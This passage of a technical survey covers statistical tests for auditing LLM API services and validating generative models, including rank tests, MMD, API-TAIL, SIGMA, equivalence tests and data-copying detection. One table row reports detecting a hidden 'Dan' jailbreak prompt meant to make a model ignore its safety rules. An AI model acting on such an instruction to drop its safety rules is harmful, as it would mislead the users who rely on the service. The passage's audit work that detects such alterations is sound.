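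Bias probably isn't the whole explanation, because the likelihood ratio involves no shortcut and still did badly. When no reply occurs twice, this statistic depends only on the log-likelihood of the replies, which has the blind spot described earlier. In the sum of absolute differences, a rare reply that occurs once adds almost exactly 1, so without repeats the sum is close to m whatever the service returned.

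The experiment also changes both whether the auditor knows the probabilities and how the test compares texts. The goodness-of-fit statistics count only exact matches, while the Hamming kernel also counts partial ones. The kernel's advantage at larger sample sizes may therefore come from a better way of comparing texts rather than from what the auditor knows.

With 250 replies from the service, Gao and colleagues raised the number of reference replies from 250 to as many as 10,000. Power rose slightly for most statistics and much more for the two-sample version of the sum of absolute differences. By the effective-size rule, going to 10,000 reference replies raises the effective size only from 125 to 244.

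### Ranking each reply against the reference

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, combine the reference model's probabilities with samples from it. Their test has four steps:

1. Get one reply from the service for each of 100 prompts, and 100 replies from the reference for each.
2. Score every reply by the average log rank of its tokens under the reference, where the most probable next token has rank 1, the second most probable has rank 2, and so on.
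3. For each prompt, find the share of reference replies that score lower than the service's reply, breaking ties at random.
4. Use the Cramér–von Mises test to check whether the 100 shares are uniform between 0 and 1.

This test applies the probability integral transform to a single score, estimating the cumulative probability from samples. It counts as a model-based test by the definition used here, because computing the ranks requires the reference model itself, not just a file of its replies. Zhu and colleagues chose the log rank after comparing how well five scores, including the log-likelihood, separated original models from altered ones.

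The experiment compared the test with the Hamming MMD test and with a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the same log-rank scores. It varied the share of replies from the altered model between 0% and 100% and averaged the power over all shares. A test that can't detect the alteration should score about 5%. The table gives results for ordinary user prompts.

| Alteration | Rank test | MMD | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
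|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 39.2% | 21.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64.2% | 62.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 58.6% | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13.2% | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| Gemma-2 9B, hidden "Dan" prompt | 88.8% | 75.7% | 86.7% |

The last row concerns a hidden instruction meant to make the model ignore its safety rules. No test reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. On programming and mathematics prompts, the rank test beat MMD in six of the eight remaining cases. Zhu and colleagues report seven, but in their results MMD did better for both 4-bit Gemma and 8-bit Llama on programming.

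The rank test and MMD differed in their data, so the rank test's lead can't be attributed to its use of probabilities alone. Both used 100 replies from the service, but the rank test used 10,000 replies from the reference and MMD used 100. The rank test also covered 100 prompts, while MMD covered ten because its kernel compares replies to the same prompt and needs several for each. Gao and colleagues had found that more prompts raise the power of the Hamming test, provided the number of replies grows in proportion.

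The Kolmogorov–Smirnov results are better evidence on whether knowing the model always helps. This test used the same ranks and 10,000 reference replies as the rank test, yet it scored below MMD for every low-precision model on ordinary prompts. With hidden instructions, it beat MMD in all six cases (three instructions, each tried on two models). Its weakness is probably that it pools scores from all prompts. Some prompts lead to much more predictable replies than others, and that variation can hide a small shift within each prompt.

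A trivial difference in the text can also change a test's result. For one commercial Mistral service, the MMD test rejected every time and the rank test 19% of the time. The service left out the space at the start of each reply, which moved every character by one position. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

### Counting surprising replies

A service can legitimately run the right model with a different temperature or a default system prompt. The null hypothesis is then composite, meaning that the replies come from the reference model under some acceptable configuration. Gao and colleagues allowed two versions of each Llama model, one with 32-bit numbers and one with 16-bit numbers, and flagged a service only if its replies differed from both. They flagged 11 of 31 services in the summer of 2024.

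In October 2026, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, proposed a test for a much wider range of configurations. For each token, the auditor computes the surprisal, which is minus the log of its probability under the reference, and subtracts the expected surprisal at that point in the text. The score of a reply with L tokens is

z = Σ (surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance of the surprisal),

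where both sums run over its L tokens. If the reply comes from the reference, z is roughly standard normal. Suppose a reply has 30 tokens, and at each position the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20%. The less likely token should appear about six times. For z to exceed 3, it must appear at least 13 times.

The auditor then picks the one temperature for the whole batch that makes the z scores sum to about zero, and counts the replies with z above 3. This removes most of the shift that a different temperature causes in all the scores together, but replies from another model may still stand out individually. To set the threshold for the count, the auditor simulates honest audits under each of 16 to 19 configurations, finds the 95th percentile of the count for each, and takes the highest.

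Mei and colleagues audited services for two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for each of the 26 ordinary honest services. They also simulated audits of 200 replies in which 10% came from a similar but cheaper or older model. With replies of up to 30 tokens, power was 33% for Qwen and 89% for Gemma. With replies of up to 400 tokens, power rose to 69% for Qwen and 100% for Gemma.

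On the short replies, adapted versions of the rank test and the Hamming MMD test had zero power. The MMD test had only two replies per prompt from each side, but its power was also zero in a separate check on Qwen with ten per side, even when 25% of the replies came from the other model.

The broad null hypothesis probably explains much of this. Gao and colleagues found that the Hamming test detects a temperature change from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 at least 97% of the time. A threshold high enough to allow for legitimate differences in temperature is probably too high to detect when 10% of the samples come from a similar model.

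Probabilities alone weren't enough here either. Simpler tests that counted replies with an unusual log-likelihood, log rank or entropy under the reference had at most 13% power. When Mei and colleagues kept the z scores but fixed the temperature at 1, power fell to zero in three of the four settings.

Exact probabilities for very unlikely tokens also matter. When Mei and colleagues used only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, power for long Qwen replies dropped from 69% to 8%. Samples are a poor substitute for these probabilities because we can't use them to tell a very small probability from an even smaller one.

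The test misses some substitutes. When the replies were long, its power to detect an older Qwen model served by the model's developer was at most 7%, even with 400 replies, a quarter of which came from that model.

An audit of 200 replies costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The auditor generates reference replies once, to set the threshold, and can reuse that threshold for later audits. The rank test needs 100 new reference replies for every new prompt.

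### From reference models to human data

In all these audits, the reference is another language model, not human writing. The evidence against the general claim still applies when a developer tests a model against human texts, because the developer has samples from one side (the texts) and probabilities from the other (the model), as in the audits. The problem with exact matches also applies, since long human texts almost never repeat.

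The rankings of the tests may not hold when a model is compared with human writing, because a copy with 8-bit weights is only a slightly altered version of the reference, while human writing can differ from a model in many ways at once. The Hamming test in its current form would also rarely apply. An auditor can ask a service for ten replies to the same prompt, but few datasets contain ten human continuations of the same opening. The rank test needs only one human continuation per opening, and a developer can generate the other 100 with the model.

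API-TAIL would need larger changes to test a model against human writing. It is designed to ignore a mismatch in temperature, which is harmless in an audit but would be an error in a model of human writing. It also counts only surprising replies, whereas Cao, Valiant and Liang found that human text was on average less surprising to several open models than the models' own output. A developer would have to keep the temperature fixed and also count unusually predictable texts.

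## Why enough data rejects every fitted model

A developer who tests a language model on enough human texts will reject it, even if a model of that design could represent human writing perfectly. The model was trained on a finite set of texts. A different set would have led to slightly different probabilities, and no finite set gives exactly the right ones.

Suppose real data follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the model is a normal distribution whose mean is the average of 1,000 training points. That average is typically off by 1/√1,000, or about 0.032. With 100 test points, the standard error of their mean is 0.1, so the model's error is too small to detect reliably. With 100,000 test points, the standard error is about 0.003 and the model's mean is typically ten standard errors off, so a test will usually reject the model even if the test points were kept out of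 training.

### When the error becomes visible

Suppose a family of models with r parameters contains the true distribution, and we fit it by maximum likelihood to N training points. For m fresh test points, the likelihood-ratio statistic t is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of the test data under the parameters that fit it best and its log-likelihood under the trained parameters. If the trained parameters were exactly right, t would follow a chi-squared distribution with r degrees of freedom, which has mean r.

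Let a be the error of the trained parameters and b the error of the parameters fitted to the test data. Near its maximum the log-likelihood is approximately quadratic, so

t ≈ m (a − b)ᵀ F (a − b),

where the matrix F, the Fisher information, measures how strongly the density responds to each parameter. We can choose the units of the parameters so that F is the identity matrix. Each component of a then has variance 1/N, and each component of b has variance 1/m. The two errors are independent because they come from separate data, so their variances add up:

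average of t ≈ m · r · (1/N + 1/m) = r(1 + m/N).

With two parameters and ten times as much test data as training data, the test statistic averages 22, while the 5% threshold is 5.99. The test rejects this model 76% of the time. It rejects 22% of the time if the two data sets are the same size, and 7% if the test set is a tenth the size of the training set.

In *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026) fitted the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution to 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 points drawn from a standard normal. They then checked each fit with a test sensitive to any smooth deviation. In each case the median p-value started near 0.5, as it should for a correct model, and fell sharply once the test set became larger than the training set.

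For a given amount of training data, models with more parameters can be rejected with fewer test points. Badaracco and colleagues show that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true density and the fitted one averages r/(2N) for a model with r parameters and N training points. Each parameter contributes equally, because the data determine a parameter poorly only when it has little effect on the density. The most powerful test, which requires knowledge of P, could detect this error from roughly N/r test points, or a few hundred for a model with 383 parameters and 100,000 training points. The likelihood-ratio test above has to search all 383 directions, so it needs about 12,000 points to reject that model half of the time. These formulas assume that N is much larger than r, so they don't apply directly to networks with millions of weights.

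Such a rejection matters more for some uses of the model than for others. If later steps check the generated data exactly, a small error only reduces efficiency. But physicists also use fitted models to describe the known background in searches for new particles, where an error in the fit can be mistaken for one.

### Letting the model move within its fit error

The likelihood-ratio test above treats the trained model as exact. A composite null hypothesis can instead include every model whose parameters are within the error of the fit. In the two-parameter example, multiplying the threshold by 1 + m/N allows for this error. With ten times as much test data as training data, the threshold rises from 5.99 to 65.9, and the test again rejects a correct model 5% of the time.

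The higher threshold reduces power. Dividing t by 1 + m/N replaces the factor m with mN/(m + N), which is the effective sample size of a two-sample test that compares the test data with the training data instead of generated samples. However many test points there are, the test can't detect errors smaller than the noise in N training points.

For more complicated densities, Badaracco and colleagues propose a method called SIGMA:

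1. Fit a mixture of K normal distributions to the training data.
2. Estimate the standard errors of all its parameters from the derivatives of the log density with respect to them. (The S in SIGMA stands for "score", but here the word means these derivatives and not the gradient used in Stein tests.)
3. Let the parameters move to fit the test data better, with a penalty of half the squared move, measured in standard errors.
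4. Repeat step 3, but also let the density change through 500 Gaussian bumps spread over the data, much as in the New Physics Learning Machine (NPLM).
5. Take twice the difference between the two penalised log-likelihoods as the test statistic.

If a small change in the parameters explains the mismatch, both fits in steps 3 and 4 include it and it mostly cancels. A large statistic therefore means the data differ from the model in a way fit error can't explain.

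The threshold must also account for the fit error. The tester can draw parameters from a normal distribution around the fitted values, generate a test set from each draw and compute the statistic. Another option is the parametric bootstrap, which treats the fitted model as the truth. The tester draws a new training set of N points from it, fits a new model from scratch, and tests the new model on m fresh points from the old one. The tester repeats this many times, using the gap between the new and old models to approximate the gap between the fitted model and the real distribution. Unlike the normal approximation, the bootstrap also captures the variation that occurs when the fitting algorithm reaches different solutions.

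With 100,000 training points, the table shows the largest test set for which the median p-value stayed near 0.5. The toy data have two features, one with two peaks and one with a long tail. The jet data are simulated sprays of particles, and a neural network compressed each spray to four numbers.

| Test | Toy data | Jet data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary null hypothesis | About 10,000 | Less than 10,000 |
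| Composite, normal approximation | About 20,000 | About 10,000 |
| Composite, parametric bootstrap | 200,000, the largest size tried | About 20,000 |

The jet results are for mixtures of 256 and 512 normals. A mixture of 128 did visibly worse, probably because it was too simple to describe the jets. The composite test is meant to reject such a model, because its standard errors account only for the noise in the fit. Apart from this case, the experiments mainly show how seldom the test rejects an adequate model, and provide less evidence about how often it rejects an inadequate one.

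The width of the bumps also matters, and making them a quarter as wide on the toy data raised the bootstrap's median p-value above 0.5. Fitted mixtures tend to contain narrow spikes where training points happened to cluster. The bootstrap draws its test sets from a model with these spikes, but the real data come from a distribution without them, so the simulated statistics are too large and the test becomes too lenient.

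SIGMA works only in a few dimensions, because the number of parameters grows with the square of the dimension. Badaracco and colleagues therefore also tried normalizing flows. They trained 512 flows on resampled versions of the training set, combined up to 128 of them in a weighted average, and let the weights vary within their standard errors. On the toy data, 128 flows were enough to keep the median p-value at about 0.43 with up to 200,000 test points. On the jet data, allowing for the uncertainty in the weights made no difference, and with 20,000 test points the test rejected even the combination of 128 flows. Changing the weights of fixed flows can't correct an error they all share. They considered a full bootstrap too computationally demanding, because it would require retraining the whole ensemble for every simulated data set.

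### Trained flows fail earlier than their training data require

Cappelli and colleagues reported the results of their NPLM tests of normalizing flows as Z-scores, which express a p-value in standard deviations of a normal distribution. A Z-score of 1.64 corresponds to a p-value of 5%, and a Z-score of 5.93 corresponds to 1.5 in a billion. They couldn't estimate such small p-values by counting simulated results, so they fitted a chi-squared distribution to the null values and read the p-values from its tail.

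Their artificial data came from mixtures of three normal distributions. They trained one flow for each combination of dimension and training-set size. The table gives the median Z-scores with 10,000 generated points and 100,000 points from the true distribution.

| Training points | 4 dimensions | 8 dimensions | 20 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.88 | 8.88 | 14.46 | 14.97 |
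| 200,000 | 4.79 | 9.90 | 6.45 | 7.32 |
| 500,000 | 1.93 | 3.01 | 2.07 | 3.06 |

More training data generally helped. The exception in eight dimensions may just reflect an unlucky training run.

For the four-dimensional flow with 500,000 training points, the median Z-score rose from 0.39 with 5,000 generated points to 5.93 with 40,000. This clear rejection with a test set only 8% of the size of the training set suggests more than unavoidable estimation error. The sizes alone don't establish this, because a model with many parameters can be rejected with a relatively small test set even when its only error is unavoidable. But NPLM is far from the most powerful test possible. Its null values in this problem resemble a chi-squared distribution with about 98 degrees of freedom, so it behaves roughly like a test of 98 features. If the flow had used its training data as efficiently as possible,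 the statistic would grow by a factor of at most about 1.08, giving a typical Z-score of around 0.5 rather than 5.93.

The flow is therefore worse than it could have been with the same training data. Training may have stopped too early or overfitted, or the flow's design may be at fault. Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that flows transform noise smoothly, so they tend to leave some probability in the empty space between separate peaks.

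### Which distribution serves as the reference

NPLM compares a large reference sample with a smaller data sample. Cappelli and colleagues tried both the true distribution and the generator as the reference, for the four-dimensional flow and for FlowSim, a flow-based generator of particle jets. The table lists the sizes of the smaller sample.

| Size of smaller sample | Flow, truth as reference | Flow, generator as reference | FlowSim, full simulation as reference | FlowSim, generator as reference |
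|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.84 |
| 20,000 | 3.70 | 1.93 | 1.62 | 1.31 |
| 40,000 | 5.93 | 4.05 | – | – |
| 50,000 | – | – | 3.82 | 3.52 |
| 100,000 | – | – | 7.08 | 6.47 |

Cappelli and colleagues suggest that generators put probability where real data almost never occur. Suppose a model puts 1% of its points in a gap where only 0.001% of the real data fall, and is otherwise correct. A generated point in the gap is a thousand times more probable under the model than under the true distribution, so it is strong evidence of an error. Real points hardly ever fall in the gap, and elsewhere they are only 1% less probable under the model. The expected log-likelihood ratio per data point is therefore about six times larger when generated points are tested against the true distribution than when real points are tested against the model.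 A model that misses a region of the real data is easier to detect by testing real points against the model.

The choice of reference also affects how much data and computation the test needs. If the reference is the true distribution, the tester can compute the null distribution once and use it for every generator, but this takes a lot of real data. If the reference is the generator, the tester can easily draw a large reference sample, but must compute a new null distribution for each generator.

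Cappelli and colleagues also use the results to limit how many points to generate. With the full simulation as the reference, the typical Z-score for FlowSim reaches 1 at about 10,000 jets and 3 at about 40,000. A physicist who needs only a few thousand jets is unlikely to notice the errors. The limit depends on the test, though, and the errors could affect a more sensitive analysis with fewer jets.

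### Reporting a distance with an interval

Diefenbacher and colleagues argue that because real and generated distributions never match exactly, validation should measure how large the differences are and where they lie. More data then make these estimates more precise instead of producing an ever smaller p-value.

For example, if a classifier labels 53% of 4,000 held-out points correctly, a 95% interval for its accuracy is 51.5% to 54.5%. The total variation distance is then at least 0.03, twice the amount by which 51.5% exceeds chance. With 400,000 points and the same accuracy, the p-value would be practically zero, but the interval would only narrow to 52.8% to 53.2%. This method needs only samples from the model, but it gives no upper bound on the distance.

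MMD and KSD allow two-sided intervals. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* explains that the estimate of either squared distance is approximately normal in large samples if P and Q differ, so the tester can add and subtract 1.96 standard errors. MMD requires samples from the model, and KSD requires its score. The intervals are least reliable for the best models, because the normal approximation is poor when the true distance is close to zero. At zero, the estimate follows a different, skewed distribution.

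A classifier can also show how the error is distributed. Diefenbacher and colleagues convert its output into a weight for each generated point, the estimated ratio of the real density to the model's. For a good model, the weights cluster around one. A long tail of large weights means the model underrepresents some regions. To check the classifier, the tester can apply the weights to the generated points and see whether each variable then has the same distribution as in the real data. If not, the classifier is unreliable.

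### Testing against a tolerance

If a tester can say how large an error is acceptable, the null hypothesis can be that the distance D between P and Q is at most a tolerance θ. Rejecting it shows that the model's error is too large. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) builds such a test on MMD, which becomes the ordinary two-sample test when θ = 0. The paper recommends reading a failure to reject as "within tolerance", but the test can also fail to reject because there is too little data.

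To show that a model is good enough, the tester has to reverse the hypotheses. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that D is at least θ, and rejecting it is evidence that the model is within tolerance. Drug regulators use equivalence tests to decide whether a generic drug works like the original. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) shows how to turn a test of the first hypothesis into a test of the reversed one. The paper recommends keeping the same statistic and computing a new threshold, because the theory usually gives the required constants only roughly.

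*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* does this for KSD and MMD. Let γ be the threshold that the ordinary KSD test gets from its bootstrap, on the scale of the unsquared distance. Because KSD obeys a form of the triangle inequality, the estimate differs from the true distance by more than γ at most about 5% of the time in large samples. This leads to three possible results:

- If the estimate is above θ + γ, the model is outside the tolerance.
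- If the estimate is below θ − γ, the model is within the tolerance.
- If the estimate is in between, there isn't enough data to decide.

Suppose the model is a standard normal distribution, the kernel is Gaussian with σ = 1, and the tester would accept an error of 0.1 in the mean. An error of that size gives a KSD of 0.076, so the tolerance θ is 0.076. The bootstrap threshold γ is about 2.2/√m, where m is the number of real data points. With fewer than about 850 points, γ is larger than θ and no model can pass. Even a perfect model needs about 2,100 points to pass half of the time. Showing that a model is outside the tolerance also takes more data. If the mean is off by 0.15, the ordinary KSD test needs about 250 points to reject half of the time, while the test with the tolerance needs about 3,000.

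Allowing a tolerance can increase the amount of data needed much more when there are many categories. With a million equally likely categories, telling exact equality from an L1 distance of 0.9 takes on the order of 1,200 data points. A tolerance of 0.1 raises this to the 72,000 given earlier.

*Kernel Tests of Equivalence* also describes a version based on the normal approximation. It has more power than the bootstrap version, but when θ is small it accepts models outside the tolerance too often.

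Choosing θ is difficult because a KSD or MMD value has no obvious meaning. The tester can translate it into a familiar error, as with the mean above. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* suggests choosing the smallest θ that gives the test a desired power, but this ties the tolerance to the amount of data instead of to what the application needs. A tolerance also permits any error that barely changes the distance. In the earlier example with two distant modes, the model weighted the modes 50/50 and the data 80/20, yet the KSD was at most 0.017. With θ at 0.076, the test would accept that model given enough data.

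### Testing which of two models is closer

Developers often have to choose between two imperfect models, Q₁ and Q₂. The null hypothesis of a relative test is that Q₁ is at least as close to the real data as Q₂, and the test rejects this hypothesis if Q₂ is significantly closer. In *Informative Features for Model Comparison*, Jitkrittum, Sangkloy and colleagues (2018) motivate such tests by citing an earlier study in which an MMD test rejected every adversarial network examined.

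The tests differ in what they need from the two models.

| Test | Needed from each model | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Rel-MMD | Samples | The two MMDs from the real data |
| Rel-UME | Samples | Gaps in average similarity at a few chosen locations |
| Rel-FSSD | Score | Stein witness functions at a few chosen locations |
| Relative KSD | Score, possibly estimated by sampling hidden variables | The two KSDs |
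| Likelihood comparison | Normalised density | Average log-likelihoods of the real data |

Jitkrittum and colleagues introduced Rel-UME and Rel-FSSD. Both tests compute the difference between two models' squared distances from the data and reject the null hypothesis if it is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. Ordinary tests are uninformative here because both models are wrong, but the theory behind this threshold requires them to be, since the difference might not be approximately normal otherwise.

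Tests that use a model's score can detect differences that are hard to see in samples. In one experiment, the true distribution and both models were restricted Boltzmann machines, and the models differed from the truth only in a single connection, by 0.35 and 0.30. With 2,000 data points, Rel-FSSD had high power to identify the better model, while Rel-UME and Rel-MMD had low power. Kanagawa and colleagues found that their relative KSD test also outperformed Rel-MMD when a few hidden variables explained high-dimensional data.

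But Rel-FSSD, like other Stein tests, is insensitive to the weights of separate modes. Suppose the real data are an equal mixture of two normal distributions, and each of the two models has only one of them, a different one in each case. Rel-UME finds no difference in fit, because at each mode one model has too much probability and the other has too little by the same amount. Rel-FSSD favours whichever model has the mode where the tester places the test location.

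Jitkrittum and colleagues also compared two adversarial networks, one trained on photographs of smiling celebrities and one on photographs of celebrities who weren't smiling. When the data were real photographs without smiles, Rel-UME correctly identified the second network as better 57% of the time with ten locations and 100% with 40. When they compared two samples from the same network, Rel-UME never rejected. When they just chose the sample with the lower Fréchet Inception Distance, each sample won about half of the time.

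The locations can also show where each model is better. Between the 15th and 17th rounds of training on handwritten digits, one network improved at drawing 6s and got worse at drawing 3s and 9s. An overall score would combine these changes into one number.

When both models have normalised densities, the tester can compare their average log-likelihoods, because the unknown entropy of the data cancels in the difference. Gao, Sun and Su simulated this in ten dimensions with 1,000 test points. Their intervals for the difference had about the right coverage. Intervals based on KSD or MMD were also valid but had less power. Intervals based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far points must move to match, failed. The bias of that estimate shrinks like m^(−1/d), so in ten dimensions ten times as much data reduces it by only 21%.

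A few dozen data points can be enough to detect a difference between two models. On a set of trivia questions, 100 answers showed that the language model Llama3-8B gave the correct answers higher probability than Mistral-7B did. With 50 answers, the usual normal interval for the difference included zero, but an interval corrected for the skewness of the differences excluded it.

With enough data, a relative test will also favour one of almost any two models, however small the difference, so the interval is more informative than the test result. Which model is favoured also depends on the distance used. Gao, Sun and Su compared a normalizing flow and a variational autoencoder with the same diffusion model on CIFAR-10 photographs. The autoencoder was far better than the flow by likelihood, with an average log-likelihood about 8,500 below the diffusion model's, compared with more than 118,000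 below for the flow. But the flow had the better Fréchet Inception Distance, 83 against 176. The Kullback–Leibler divergence heavily penalises a model that gives some real images almost no probability, even if most of its own images look fairly realistic.

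## What a passed test leaves open

The strength of the evidence from a pass depends on the test's power. Suppose a test rejects correct models 5% of the time and models with a certain error 6% of the time. Then 95% of the correct models pass and so do 94% of the wrong ones, so a pass is almost no evidence that the error is absent. If the test instead rejects the wrong models 95% of the time, a pass is strong evidence.

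Power always refers to a stated difference, so a tester who reports a pass should also report which errors the test could have found. (The tolerance tests described earlier cover every difference above a chosen distance, but they need much more data.)

### Planting a known difference

The simplest way to measure power is to create the error and see how often the test finds it:

1. Draw two separate sets of real data, as large as the real and generated samples in the planned test.
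2. Change one of them in a known way, for example by removing a category or adding noise.
3. Run the test exactly as planned, with the same kernel, features and level.
4. Repeat with new draws and count the rejections.
5. Do the same without any change, to check that the test rejects about 5% of the time.

For a model-based test, the tester can instead draw m points from the model, alter them, and test them against the model's density or score.

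Suppose 99% of the real data follow a standard normal distribution and the other 1% form a small mode of the same width, eight standard deviations away. The model matches the main mode but never generates the small one. A sample of 100 real points has a 37% chance of containing nothing from the small mode, and such a sample has the same distribution as a draw from the model. A test at the 5% level rejects in only 5% of these cases, so no test can have power above about 65%. A sample of 1,000 real points is almost certain to include some from the small mode, usually about ten.

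The table gives the approximate power of several tests. Both kernel tests use a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1.

| Test | 100 real points | 1,000 real points |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, equal numbers of real and generated points | 5% | 6% |
| KSD | 9% | 55% |
| Count of points in the small mode, equal numbers | 0.3% | 97% |
| Count of points in the small mode, 10,000 generated | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Lowest log density of any real point | 65% | Over 99.9% |

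MMD does badly because a mode with 1% of the data adds only about 0.01², or one part in 10,000, to the squared distance. The test would need roughly 15,000 points on each side to reject this model half the time. KSD does better because the model's score is large at the small mode. The two counts require the tester to suspect in advance where the missing mode is. The lowest log density does not require this, and it reaches the 65% ceiling because one point where the model's density is negligible is enough to reject the model.

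The ranking depends on the planted error. If the model has the small mode and the data lack it, every real point has a typical density under the model. The lowest log density then has no useful power, and neither does KSD, which is insensitive to the weights of separate modes. Counting the points in the small mode still detects the error with 1,000 real points, because the model predicts ten there and the data have none.

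Radzikowski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation*, planted differences in pretrained-network features of real music, audio and images, with 780 samples on each side. They tested the default kernels of two popular MMD scores, the Kernel Inception Distance and the Kernel Audio Distance. Both kernels detected a small shift of the mean in every run. Each detected a rotation of the features around their mean in at most 4 of 20 runs, although the rotation was at least as large a change by the transport distance the researchers used. MMDAgg, which combines many kernels, detected the rotation in at least 90% of runs.

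Missing data were harder to detect. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski divided the features into ten clusters and deleted half of the cluster whose removal moved the mean least. Each of the four kernel tests they tried, including MMDAgg, rejected in at most 7 of 50 runs.

They also found that when a cluster is removed to plant such an error, the missing points have to be replaced with fresh data. When they instead drew the replacements from the remaining points, 8% to 10% of the sample consisted of duplicates. MMDAgg detected these duplicates in every run even when no cluster was missing, so its apparent power against the missing cluster was partly an artefact.

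### A copier passes

Xu and Reinert ran one experiment on NP-KSD, the test that estimates a score from generated samples, without introducing any difference for it to detect. They replaced the generative model with a program that picks random training images, and tested its output against held-out images. At the 5% level, the two versions of NP-KSD rejected the output 3% and 1% of the time on handwritten digits, and 6% and 2% on CIFAR-10 photographs. MMDAgg rejected it 6% of the time on the digits and 7% on the photographs.

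They ran this control to check the false rejection rate, and the results are good for that purpose. But the program only reproduces its training images exactly, and it passes more easily than any of the trained models.

Larger kernels or better networks wouldn't change this. The training images are independent draws from P, so 600 different training images are also a sample from P. A test that compares them with 100 held-out images is comparing two samples from the same distribution. If the program can pick the same image twice, 600 picks from 60,000 digits contain about three repeated pairs, far too few to affect an average over all pairs.

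With unlimited output, the copier's distribution is the set of 60,000 training images, which differs from P only by sampling noise. As with any fitted model, this noise becomes detectable when the number of held-out points approaches the number of training points. With all 10,000 held-out digits, this noise increases the variance of a typical average by only 17%. Looking for repeats in the output is more promising, because 5,000 outputs would contain about 200 repeated pairs.

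An ordinary test is even easier to pass when the output is compared with the training set instead of held-out data. *Beyond Realism* (2026) found that copying can improve the measured resemblance of generated samples to the training data while making them less useful for training other models. But a resemblance can also be too close to be due to chance. *PTED* (Stone, 2026) uses a shuffling test that rejects when the distance between two samples is either unusually large or unusually small. Stone placed a narrow normal distribution on each of 256 training points and compared draws from this mixture with the training points. The usual one-sided MMD test passed the mixture however narrow the normals were, while the two-sided test rejected it once they were much too narrow.

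### What the density shows about copying

A model-based test on held-out data can directly detect a model that copies its training data. Suppose a model picks a training image and adds noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and a held-out image lies 100σ from its nearest training image. The held-out image's log density is then about 100²/2, or 5,000, lower than the training image's. One such image would be enough to reject the model, although the model would look excellent if tested only on its training images.

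Partial copying is more realistic. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are near-copies of training images and the other 90% come exactly from P. The model's density then has a high spike near each training image and is 0.9 times the true density everywhere else. Of 100 samples from the model, about ten would land on the spikes, and the chance that none would is about three in 100,000. None of 100 held-out points land there, so a log-likelihood test rejects the model.

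A Stein test misses this model because multiplying a density by 0.9 doesn't change the slope of its logarithm, so the model's score is correct at every held-out image. A two-sample test with a few hundred images also misses it, for the same reason that it misses the complete copier.

The usual check for copying is the gap between a model's average log-likelihood on training data and on held-out data. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, found that this gap revealed copying when the density could be computed exactly. For variational autoencoders, they had to use a lower bound on the likelihood, and the gap failed to distinguish models that copied from models that underfitted. The check can't be applied to generative adversarial networks because they don't provide a density.

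### Comparing generated, training and held-out data

Meehan and colleagues therefore designed a test that needs only three sets of data points: generated, training and held-out. A good model's outputs should be about as far from the training data as new real data are. The test measures the distance from each of the m held-out points and n generated points to its nearest training point. It then counts the pairs, out of mn, in which the generated point is farther away than the held-out one. If this count is U, the test statistic is

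Z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12).

If both kinds of point are equally likely to be the farther one in a pair, Z is approximately standard normal. A very negative Z suggests copying, and a very positive Z suggests a poor fit. With 200 points of each kind, Z is −3.5 if the generated point is farther in 40% of the pairs.

A model can copy in one region and fit badly in another, and the two errors can cancel in the total. Meehan and colleagues therefore also divide the data into clusters, compute Z in each and average the results. One of their variational autoencoders, trained on handwritten digits, had a Z of −8.5 in one cluster and 3.3 in another. In a two-dimensional example where they could control how closely a model copied, their statistic fell sharply as the copying increased, while the Fréchet distance barely changed. Clustering requires a lot of held-out data. For one image generator,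 they had only 50 held-out images per category, enough for three clusters.

*Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) applies the version without clusters to generators of 3D shapes. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) instead defines a copying rate that a detector has to estimate from the training data and unlimited model samples, without held-out data.

A very negative Z doesn't prove that a model copied its training data. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) gives a counterexample in ten dimensions. The data are standard normal, and the model is a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.7 that was not fitted to the training set. Its outputs cluster in the centre, where real points are densest, so they lie closer to the training points than held-out points do, and Z is −9.8.

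Their solution is to pool the two real sets and repeatedly shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" instead, leaving the generated samples unchanged. If the model hasn't copied, its samples should be no closer to the training points than to held-out points from the same source. The p-value is exact if the original split was random. It was 0.91 in the counterexample and 0.0005 when a fifth of the samples were copies.

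Majhi and Bagchi then tried several statistics on image generators trained on all or part of CIFAR-10. Four generators produced copies in at least a fifth of their outputs, and 24 others produced essentially none. Every statistic detected the four that copied. The table shows how many of the other 24 each statistic flagged when the held-out images were a random split wherever possible.

| Statistic | How the threshold was set | Flagged, of 24 |
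|---|---|---|
| Z of Meehan and colleagues | Standard normal | 10 |
| Z of Meehan and colleagues | Shuffling | 5 |
| Share of outputs nearer to a training than a held-out image | Shuffling | 7 |
| Number of near-duplicates | Shuffling | 0 |

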